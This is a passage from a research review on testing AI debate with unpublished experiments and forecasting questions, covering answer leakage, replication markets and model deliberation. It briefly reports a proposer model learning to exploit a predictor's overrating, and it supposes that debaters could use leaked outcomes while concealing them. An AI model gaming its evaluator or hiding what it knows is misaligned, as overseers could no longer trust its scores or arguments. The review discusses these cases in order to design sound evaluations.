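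The experts were much better than the models at recognizing which outcomes they could predict. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without doing the experiment, and got about 5% of the lowest-rated questions right and about 80% of the highest-rated ones. The models' accuracy was near 20% whatever rating they gave. However, the models did better on questions that the experts had rated as predictable. A debate organizer could therefore ask experts who are not taking part to rate the questions in advance, and report results separately for the predictable ones, since even good arguments may not help on the others.

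Sehwag and colleagues also varied the background information models received. Facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three points on average, but background the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. Debaters would be giving a judge model-written background, so an experimenter should check whether such background helps before attributing a change in accuracy to the debate format.

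In November 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested predictions about the training of language models. They used 682 public training runs, each with a curve showing the model's error (its loss) or, in reinforcement learning, usually its reward. The forecaster saw the first 20% of the run, its settings, a description and some of the code, and predicted eight later points on the curve. The researchers measured skill as

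skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last visible value)

so a perfect forecast scores 1 and repeating the last value scores 0. The best language model scored 0.66 on loss curves, which means that its error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value. A curve-fitting program that knew nothing about the experiment scored 0.62. On reward curves, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. Debate probably has little to add on a smooth loss curve, because the visible part already contains most of the answer.

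The team also trained 72 small models, which made a better test of argument. In half of them, a code change froze part of the network from step 150, after the visible 20% of the run, so the early curves gave no sign of its effect. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 read a description of the change and correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the cutoff worked in 46% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the final loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116.

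A debater could explain to a judge why freezing part of a network might stop it from improving. But all 36 pairs tested the same code change under different settings and random seeds, so a model could get every pair right by working out the effect of that one change. A debate experiment would need many different code changes.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tried to make predictions before search engines could find the answers. Between 5 and 23 September 2025, they collected 79 benchmark scores from 52 newly posted papers. GPT-5 predicted each score from a description of the benchmark and the experiment. With web search, its predictions were off by an average of 14.1 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25.5 points for predicting the average score every time. The researchers excluded any prediction for which the model had found the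 paper itself.

These four tests keep results from the model in different ways:

| Test | Status of the results | Barrier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished pairs | never released | no copy online | only 33 pairs |
| Sehwag and colleagues | in papers published after 31 March 2025 | date cutoff, no web search | newer models may have read the papers |
| Zhao and colleagues, public runs | in public logs | last 80% of each curve left out | models may have trained on the logs |
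| Park and colleagues, new papers | in papers just posted | prediction before search engines index them | very short window |

Only the first set relies on previously unreleased results, although the 72 runs that Zhao and colleagues trained themselves were also new. The other barriers depend on dates and search tools, which often fail in forecasting tests too.

A description of an experiment can leak its unpublished result. Park and colleagues gave the scores to the model that wrote their descriptions, so that it would describe the right experiment. A check of 60 descriptions found none that stated the score, but this is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 5%. The check might also miss subtler clues, such as extra emphasis on how hard the task was. A laboratory can reduce this risk by writing the description before it knows the result.

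### Betting on replications

Psychologists and economists have tested human forecasters on withheld results by repeating published experiments, usually with more participants, and asking other researchers to predict which findings will hold up. Robin Hanson had suggested betting on scientific results in his paper *Could Gambling Save Science?*, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. In such a prediction market, a contract pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it does not, so a price of 0.70 suggests that traders see about a 70% chance of replication.

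*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined four such projects covering 103 findings. In each, researchers answered a survey and then traded for ten days to two weeks, before the replication results were public. A forecast counted as right if it was on the correct side of 50%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
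| Psychology | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The forecasters were too optimistic. The average final price was 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. In economics, the markets were right 61% of the time, the same as if they had predicted that every finding would replicate.

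Trading may also add little to a good survey. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* reports a correlation of 0.935 between market and survey estimates across later forecasts for SCORE, a US defence research programme. Markets are an alternative to debate in which participants share their conclusions through prices but need not give their reasons.

### Discussing a claim before predicting its replication

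The repliCATS project (Collaborative Assessments for Trustworthy Science) asked people to share their reasons as well. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, tested its method on 25 people, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers in psychology. They worked in five groups of five at a two-day workshop in 2019, and every group assessed the same 25 published claims. For each claim, the procedure was:

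1. Participants read about the claim privately for about 15 minutes. They gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the probability that it would replicate, and wrote down their reasons.
2. They saw the group's anonymous estimates and reasons, then discussed them face to face for about 15 minutes with a facilitator who encouraged a range of opinions.
3. Each participant privately gave a second estimate.
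4. The researchers combined the second estimates mathematically, so the group did not have to agree.

The combined estimates were on the correct side of 50% for 21 of 25 claims (84%). Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, compare this with the 61% to 86% that markets and surveys had scored in earlier projects, and conclude that repliCATS did about as well or better. But the 95% interval for 21 out of 25 runs from about 65% to 94%, and the earlier projects used different claims. The workshop participants did not trade in a market, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

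Participants' average Brier score fell by 0.03 between their first estimates and their second, which they made after discussion. First-round scores ranged from about 0.13 to 0.25. Twenty of the 25 participants became more accurate.

Individual scores can improve even if the group's forecast does not. Suppose two people estimate the probability that a claim will replicate at 0.4 and 0.8, and it does. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. If discussion brings them both to 0.6, each scores 0.16. Their average score improves by 0.04, but the average of their original estimates was already 0.6.

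The repliCATS groups did more than converge. Wintle and colleagues report that 254 estimates moved towards the right answer, by an average of 13 percentage points, and 121 moved away from it, by an average of 11. The other 250 did not change. Over all 625 estimates, the average movement towards the truth was

(254 × 13 − 121 × 11) / 625 ≈ 3.2 points

so discussion improved the groups' average forecasts slightly. Pure convergence would have given zero.

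Leakage could account for some of this improvement, because the replication results were already public. The researchers removed ten claims that had received media attention, and facilitators asked anyone confident they knew a result to stay out of the discussion. Someone who only half remembered a result could still have influenced the group. Fraser and colleagues expected some participants to know some of the results, and they advise caution about the 84% figure.

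The other 20 groups at the workshop avoided this problem by assessing claims that nobody had yet tried to replicate. Researchers later selected a sample of those claims for replication. The project went on to assess 3,000 claims in 18 months, so this kind of discussion can be organised on a large scale.

None of these projects was a judged debate. In repliCATS, the people who argued also made the forecasts, and nobody had to defend an assigned answer. The markets had no structured argument, and the AI tests asked models for predictions but had no judge. These projects supply questions and results for comparison, but they do not show whether two opposing debaters would help a judge predict an experiment's result.

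A small change to the repliCATS procedure would test this. Two participants could argue opposite sides of a claim to a third who had not read the paper. Comparing the third person's estimates before and after the argument would show whether it helped.

### Early news and missing failures

Scientists often share their results before publishing them, through conference talks, preprints, and conversations with colleagues and funders. In a small field, the people best qualified to argue about an experiment may already have heard how it came out. CASP limits this risk by keeping the period for predictions short. A debate organiser could do the same and also ask human participants afterwards what they had heard. Models can't reliably report what was in their training data, so it is safer to test them on experiments that began after their training ended.

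The choice of experiments can also give away the answer. Papers usually introduce a new method by showing that it beats older ones, so a judge who always picks the newer method may do well on published comparisons. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing ideas, and this did not mislead the system into picking them. They could not rule out that it relied on other superficial clues.

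Unpublished results can include the failures that journals tend not to print, but a laboratory that chooses which finished experiments to contribute may submit only its successes. Organisers can prevent this by having laboratories enter experiments before they know the results, and by counting every experiment entered.

### When the experiment gives the wrong answer

A proof checked by several experts is rarely wrong, but a single experiment can easily mislead. The two earliest replication projects to run markets chose sample sizes that gave about a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. Published effects are often exaggerated, however. If the real effect is half the reported size, the chance of detecting it at the usual 5% threshold falls to about

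Φ(3.24 / 2 − 1.96) = Φ(−0.34) ≈ 37%

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and 3.24 is the expected test statistic for an effect of the reported size. A debater who correctly argued that the effect was real would then lose nearly two-thirds of the time.

The project on papers from *Nature* and *Science* collected more data whenever a first attempt to replicate a finding failed. This second stage had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the original size. Forecasters also did best on this project, although its findings may have been easier to predict.

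Computer experiments are noisy too, because training runs start from random numbers. In one set of runs, Zhao and colleagues changed only the random seed and found that the final losses had a standard deviation of 0.006. Suppose one design is truly better by 0.005. If researchers train each design once, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.0085, and the worse design looks better 28% of the time. With six runs of each, this happens about 7% of the time. Freezing part of the network had an effect of 0.116, which is far too large to be obscured by this noise.

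Laboratories should report the uncertainty in each result, and organisers should exclude experiments whose results don't clearly favour one answer. The organisers need to choose the exclusion rule before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise they could discard the questions on which their preferred method did badly.

### Paying for results

The work and money required depend mostly on whether somebody would have done the experiment anyway. The replication markets needed only organisers, forecasters and prize money, because other researchers were already repeating the studies. A repliCATS group spends about half an hour on a claim, or about 2.5 person-hours for five people.

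Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 expert hours turning published results into 405 questions, or about $830 and 18 hours per question. Each of the unpublished pairs took 110 hours, about six times as long, because experts had to carry out the research.

Experiments on small language models need less human work but a lot of computation. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimate that training one model with 486 million parameters takes about 45 hours on a single high-end chip. A hundred questions that each compared two designs, with six runs of each design, would take

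100 × 2 × 6 × 45 = 54,000 chip-hours

Fewer runs would be enough for large effects, and several questions could share the same baseline runs.

Training debaters on such questions would also require a continuing supply of new results. Lin and colleagues trained a model to propose improvements to other models, with a second model predicting how well each proposal would work. When the predictor could consult only a fixed set of past experiments, the first model learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated, and the predictor's rankings eventually became worse than random. The researchers largely prevented this by running some of the highest-rated proposals and giving the predictor the measured results. Judges who reward debaters for persuasive predictions could fail in the same way unless new experiments keep correcting them.

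### From one field to another

The withheld results available also limit what an experiment on debate can show. The 33 unpublished pairs all concern ways of prompting language models. The replication projects cover social and behavioural science, where readers can use clues such as small samples and surprising claims. These clues may be less useful in other fields. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier test in preclinical cancer research, in which 73% of the experts' forecasts predicted that a finding would replicate, but none of the five findings did.

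Even within one field, forecasting can be harder when the records are worse. Most of the training runs that Zhao and colleagues used came from large, well-documented projects. On runs that individual members of the public had uploaded, Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31, and the curve-fitting program's fell to 0.07. The researchers traced much of the drop to sparse logs. Laboratories with good records are the most able to contribute experiments to a debate test, so debaters may have better evidence in the test than in most real disputes.

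## Forecasting questions: keeping the outcome hidden

Researchers can test debate on questions about future events, such as next month's inflation rate. Unlike unpublished laboratory results, the answers don't have to be kept secret, because they do not exist yet. These questions are plentiful and cover subjects from court cases to hurricanes, but researchers have to wait for the answers. Those who don't want to wait use past events, whose outcomes can reach a forecaster in several ways.

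### What a forecasting question contains

A forecasting question needs precise wording, a source that will settle it and a deadline. For example, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues asked whether US measles cases reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 would reach 2,000 by 31 December (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). The question names the source because other organisations might count cases differently. After the deadline, someone checks the source and resolves the question as "yes" or "no", or annuls it if the source never published the figure, as happened in one case when a US government shutdown stopped the data collection.

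Until an event happens, no search engine or training set can contain its outcome. But insiders may know about a decision, such as a company's choice of launch date, before it becomes public. Some questions may also resolve before their deadline. For example, the measles count could pass 2,000 in October. Experimenters should avoid questions about decisions that somebody may already have made, and record when each participant made each forecast.

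*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a way to prove that nobody changed a forecast after committing to it. Each participant publishes a short code computed from their forecasts and a secret number, then reveals the forecasts and the number after the deadline. A changed forecast would no longer match the code. Participants also can't copy one another, because the code doesn't reveal the forecasts.

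### Live tests and backtests

In a live test of debate, researchers would record the judge's probability before and after the argument, then wait for the event, whereas a backtest gives a score the same day. Comparing one round of debate with three, and then trying a different judge, might require two waits of several months with live tests but only an afternoon with a backtest.

A clean backtest can use only events between a model's knowledge cutoff and today. Paleka and colleagues found that this window was shrinking because developers were releasing models sooner after their training data ended. A short window leaves fewer questions, all about events soon after the cutoff. It also tempts researchers to use older events, whose outcomes may be in the model's training data.

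### Clues in the question

Knowing that a backtest question has already resolved can reveal its answer, as with the question about Queen Elizabeth living to 100. Halawi and colleagues (2024) collected questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asked whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Nobody could have confirmed a "no" by January 2024, so the answer had to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset had resolved early like this. All the questions in a dataset by Tao and colleagues (2025) had resolved by August 2024, and at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that. The remedy is to keep only questions for which researchers could have confirmed either answer by now.

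A different problem is that questions written after the event can give away the outcome through their details. Dai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn news articles into questions that someone might have asked beforehand. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they acknowledge that this judgment is subjective.

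To measure how much such clues reveal, they trained a small language model from 2021 to answer the questions without any documents. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, when always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. The team then generated new four-option questions with a newer model and better instructions, and the small model still scored 55%, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was only 55% and 59%. This check serves the same purpose as the answers-only judge in an invented world, and researchers could run it before spending money on debaters.

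News-based questions also leave out things that people would have asked about. Forecasters in 2024 could reasonably have asked what a company would earn in the third quarter of 2025. If the company closed in early 2025, the correct answer is zero, but a question writer working from later news is unlikely to think of the company.

### Search results from the future

A forecaster in a backtest often gets a search engine restricted to pages from before a cutoff date. The restriction is unreliable because websites update old pages without changing their dates, and sidebars and comments show current news. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages dated between January and September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

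Even correctly dated pages can leak information about the outcome, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster could notice that a virology institute seems oddly important even if none of the pages mentions the pandemic.

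A filter that removes pages with later information can fix the first problem but not the second. It can also make forecasting too easy, because the original version of a removed page might have contained evidence for the wrong answer. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a dated collection of reliable pages with a simple word-matching program, which contains no information about later events but may find less useful material.

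### Cutoffs that are only approximate

A developer publishes a knowledge cutoff to tell users when a model's information may be out of date, but the date does not guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. For some models, the cutoff covers only the main training data, and later feedback from users can add newer information. Paleka and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which had a stated cutoff of October 2023. It first reported no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, but gave the correct date of their November meeting after the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023. They could not confirm that later information had leaked into its training, because newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting in November and the model may have guessed the date.

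A model's system prompt can also contain information about events after its training cutoff. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. It is safest to use only events after the model's release, provided nobody has updated its system prompt since.

### Measuring a leak

Researchers often check for memorized outcomes by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can give a false positive. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorized an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model's training data is more informative about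 the world close to its cutoff, so its scores can fall on later questions even without a leak.

Forecasts and outcomes alone provably cannot separate legitimate knowledge from memorized outcomes, however many questions a researcher scores. The researcher needs outside information, such as how accuracy changes around the model's training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in accuracy there suggests a leak.

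The other option is to compare the model with a second one whose knowledge fades at a similar rate but whose training data contains none of the outcomes. Suppose the first model's Brier score is 0.05 better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, and the second model's is 0.03 better. The leak is then worth 0.02. If the first model scored 0.14 on the earlier questions, its leakage-adjusted score is

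0.14 + 0.02 = 0.16

Zhang and Stadie tested their methods by creating a leak of known size. They trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. One document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01 relative to the other's, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Questions with no documents showed no gain.

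Even a vague memory of the outcome can improve a forecast a lot. Suppose a model with no such memory would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a half-remembered headline moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. Leaks help most when the outcome was surprising. With 64 documents, the gain on the hardest fifth of the questions was 13 times the gain on the easiest fifth. A debater with such a memory would therefore seem most insightful when it argued for an outcome that few people expected.

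Among current models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of a leak. GPT-5.5's advantage over forecasts archived in real time dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). However, one side of the cutoff had only 60 questions, and a comparison with other models gave a smaller, non-significant drop of 0.034. Researchers also can't correct for the leak simply by adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's score. In the experiment with the planted leak, the drop at the cutoff was about twice the average gain per question, because training on the outcomes had also made the model worse at later questions.

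The team found no significant leaks at the cutoffs of three other current models, but its test could have missed effects smaller than roughly 0.05 to 0.11. By comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was only 0.015 on the questions by Bosse and colleagues. The methods also assume a model without search, so they cannot correct for an article that a debater finds during the test.

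### Copied forecasts and ForecastBench

A model can also forecast well by copying people. Starting in May 2023, users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and posted their reasons. A model that has read their page can match human accuracy without doing any forecasting. Testing models before the outcome is known does not solve this problem, because market prices are public then too.

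ForecastBench, an ongoing live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how useful a market price can be. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the other half from statistics such as conflict counts and share prices. For each market question, the organisers record a price ten days before forecasts are due and share it with the forecasters. They also run their own baseline models with and without that price.

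*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of the results, compares these runs on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and always saying 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024 forecasts) | 75.6 |
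| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than always saying 50% when they weren't shown the price. When they were shown it, they would have scored better by repeating it. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than a forecaster who had submitted the price unchanged. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the newer price on the day forecasts were due, which was a stricter test, and found none clearly better after allowing for the number of comparisons. Dominus acknowledges that a forecast close to the price does not prove that a model copied it.

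The leaderboard also compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute says that the statistical adjustment needed to compare them with newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison measures improving AI systems against a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting services, but the institute shares its concern and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

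A more direct comparison suggests that bots nearly match professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The four best individual forecasters in the 2026 contest were still people.

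These results make forecasting a useful place to test debate, because the best AI systems now have enough knowledge to serve as debaters that most human judges could not match. They also set a demanding standard, because a judge who ends a debate with a good probability estimate may have learned no more than the market price.

### How debate spreads a leak

A judge answering alone has only its own training data, but in a debate it also receives information from the debaters' training data and anything they look up. Debaters are usually stronger models than the judge, and stronger models are often newer. If the judge's training data ends in March and a debater's ends in September, the debater's data may include the outcome of a question resolved in June. Experimenters should therefore use only questions resolved after the latest training cutoff of any participant.

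Search makes the comparison more uneven. Suppose each search has a 1% chance of turning up the outcome, and the judge makes five searches when answering alone. In a debate, two debaters make five searches in each of three rounds, or 30 in all. The chance that someone finds the outcome is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5% for direct answering

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% for debate

If finding a leaked outcome improves a Brier score from 0.20 to nearly zero, debate gains about 0.04 from the extra searches alone. The method that searches most would appear to reason best, even if the arguments had no value.

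The leak may also not show in the transcript, because a debater who has seen the outcome can select the evidence that turned out to matter without mentioning the outcome itself. When the experimenter assigns the sides, the debater with the right answer can use the leaked fact, while its opponent has good reason not to mention it. The leak would then make honest debaters win more often, which is the result supporters of debate hope to see.

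Market prices cause a milder version of the problem. If a debater quotes one, the judge gets a strong forecast that a judge working alone lacks, though the price does not reveal the outcome.

### Frozen documents and equal access

Experimenters can keep searches from revealing the outcome by collecting the documents before the event and allowing no further searches. Bosse and colleagues did this in a test without debate. Their agents researched each question on the web in late October 2025, and other models later made forecasts from the saved research. The team could add Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released near the end of the year, without giving it newer articles. Saving the documents doesn't prevent leaks from training data, so a model whose training data covers the outcomes still can't be tested this way.

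Everyone in a debate experiment should also get documents retrieved on the same day. In a further experiment, Bosse and colleagues broke 500 questions into smaller ones, researched those too, and improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. But they did the extra research two days after the original. Two days of news may not explain the gain, but a debate experiment could easily make the same mistake if debaters searched after the judge had answered alone.

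The judge working alone should have access to everything the debaters can read. If it then does as well as the judge who heard the debate, the benefit probably came from the documents. If it does worse, the debaters may have helped only by picking out the relevant pages from more material than a weak judge can handle. That is useful, but a neutral summary might do the same with fewer resources.

Experimenters can handle prices by removing them or by showing them to everyone. Removing them means blocking prediction markets and also deleting the odds that news articles quote. This comes closer to an open research problem, which usually has no market. If everyone sees the price, the experimenters can score only the improvement on it, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose. Suppose the price is 0.60, the judge says 0.80 after the debate, and the event happens. The improvement is

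(0.60 − 1)² − (0.80 − 1)² = 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12

A judge who repeats the market price scores zero. This version tests whether debate can add anything to what a crowd already knows, which is harder than improving on a judge's unaided guess.

### The cost of waiting and checking

The main drawback of a live test is the wait for outcomes. Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, began writing their questions in late September 2025 and finished resolving them in late January 2026. Other experiments can run in the meantime, but debaters in training would get no reward from real outcomes for months.

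Language models now do most of the other work of writing questions, screening them and finding their outcomes. The team gave AI agents 2,500 short texts, mainly news articles, to start from. The agents researched them on the web and wrote 14,073 questions. Other agents rejected questions that looked ambiguous, too easy or hard to check, and 1,499 remained after the team removed duplicates. Three agents then looked up each outcome, and a fourth stepped in when they disagreed.

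A human forecaster checked 100 of the outcomes and found four errors. Two answers were wrong, and two questions should have had no answer. The team estimates an error rate of about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. It also estimates that about 4% of its questions need annulling, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. Outside experts rated 149 questions before the outcomes were known. They accepted 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

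Checking an outcome by hand took an average of 13 minutes, so doing all 1,499 would take

1,499 × 13 / 60 ≈ 325 hours

SciPredict needed 18 expert hours for each question it drew from published experiments. Automation saves most of that time, but its errors are systematic. Agents have trouble confirming that something obscure did not happen. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list. The agents found no news reports of this and got the answer wrong, because the reliable source was a database that they had trouble searching. If a debate had been scored against their answer, a debater who had read the database correctly would have lost.

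Wrong outcomes are especially damaging under log loss. Paleka and colleagues work out the effect for questions whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a share *η* of the outcomes is wrong, a forecaster gets the best average by never going closer to 0 or 1 than

2*η* / (1 + 2*η*)

With 5% errors, this is about 0.09. A judge who was rightly 99% sure after a good debate would get a better score by saying 91%. Experimenters who use log loss should therefore have a person check the outcomes, starting with those that contradict a confident judge.

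Answering "no" is also a good rule for some automated questions. About 71% of the outcomes were "no", and questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". A debater who points this out helps the judge, but one sentence of advice before the test would also help.

### Questions that never resolve

Forecasting platforms favour questions that resolve soon and interest their users. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket concentrates on sport and cryptocurrency prices, while many questions on Manifold concern users' personal lives. In the version of ForecastBench they examined, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions, although many clients want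 a range of possible outcomes and the reasons behind it. Many questions also leave little to argue about. Half the market questions that Dominus studied had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

Success on such questions may not carry over to more useful ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that a test about a year earlier found AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A test also needs more of these questions, because each one counts only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, an experimenter needs about five questions to get one that resolves.

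Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A debate between two such forecasters might have moved the judge toward the mistake they shared.

Causal questions are harder still because events can't be rerun. If a government raises a tax and unemployment rises, nobody can observe what would have happened if the tax had stayed the same. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then see the effect of the decision directly, but the questions are again about an invented world.

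Many research and policy disputes never produce an outcome that both sides would accept as decisive. A researcher can instead ask about a measurable consequence, such as the unemployment rate two years after a reform. But people who disagree about whether the reform was worthwhile may make the same prediction about unemployment, and a debate scored on that prediction would not test what they disagree about.

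## Forecasting questions: what discussion and argument add

Several experiments have tested whether deliberation, which has no opposing sides or judge, improves forecasts by people or models. There seems to be no published trial in which two debaters argued for opposite answers to an unresolved question and a judge then gave a probability.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) comes closest to testing AI debate on forecasting questions. One of its prompts has a model simulate a three-turn debate between two skilled sides arguing in good faith. But one model writes both sides, so neither can bring in a fact the forecaster lacks.

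Deliberation trials are still informative about debate because they measure whether an exchange contains useful evidence or reasoning, which it must for a judge to benefit from it. They cannot show what happens when a participant is trying to win.

### Different models and copies of one model

In Schneider and Schramm's trial, groups of three models made forecasts on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, then revised them after reading one another's. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others consisted of three copies of one of these models. The researchers also varied whether all three models received the same background facts or each received a different set.

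| Group | Background facts | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Different models | separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The one significant gain, a drop in log loss from 0.501 to 0.481, is small. It corresponds to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% (e^−0.501) to 61.8%.

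The result may also be a fluke. Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple testing. If deliberation did nothing, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one *p*-value below 0.05. The simplest correction divides the threshold by four, giving 0.0125. The result's *p*-value is slightly above that, as is the *p*-value of 0.014 obtained with Brier scores.

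Copies of one model gained nothing from the exchange. Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies share the same errors, so reading a copy's reasons adds no new perspective. However, most of the worsening in log loss came from Gemini, whose loss rose by about 0.05, while Claude's fell slightly. With about 67 questions per model, none of these changes was significant.

The researchers had expected models to gain most from deliberation when each held different facts. But the facts, which a model had summarized from Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve forecasts even before the models deliberated. The trial therefore could not test whether models benefit from pooling useful information.

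### Giving each copy its own evidence

Copies of a model may gain from discussion if each has read something different. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a backtest in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* on 375 Polymarket questions, each with up to 30 documents collected before the market resolved. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini each read the most relevant half of the documents and a different share of the rest. After the copies exchanged forecasts and reasons once, their combined Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.178.

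A simple model shows why separate evidence might help. Suppose half of each forecaster's error comes from the shared documents and half from the private ones, and the two parts vary equally and independently. The correlation between two forecasters' errors is then

0.5² / (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5

Averaging three such forecasts leaves (1 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or two-thirds, of the variance of a single forecast's error. If all the errors were identical, averaging would not reduce the variance. In practice, documents about one event tend to repeat one another, so the private parts are not fully independent.

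When the copies exchanged numbers without reasons, they scored 0.211, so the benefit depended on the reasons. The evidence that dividing the documents helped is weaker. Copies that had all read everything scored 0.193 after deliberating. The version with divided documents averaged 0.189 over three repeat runs, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the difference could easily be chance.

A third round of discussion worsened the score from 0.178 to 0.196. Li and colleagues attribute this to the copies converging on a consensus once they had shared their private evidence. *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated markets. Three agents that discussed their trades nearly halved the largest fall in the portfolio's value compared with a single agent, but four agents that talked for five rounds lost money. The extra rounds may not have caused the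 loss, since the number of agents also changed.

Debate might keep participants from converging, because each debater has a reason to look for evidence that the other would leave out. Unlike cooperating forecasters, though, debaters also have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their own side.

### Forecasting the World Cup

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, avoided leakage by collecting forecasts before the events. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite who would win each of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. Each model made four separate forecasts per event. The researchers then formed four discussion groups, each with one forecast from each model. The models in each group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed on a winner and a probability.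 The models had no web search, and their training data ended before the draw.

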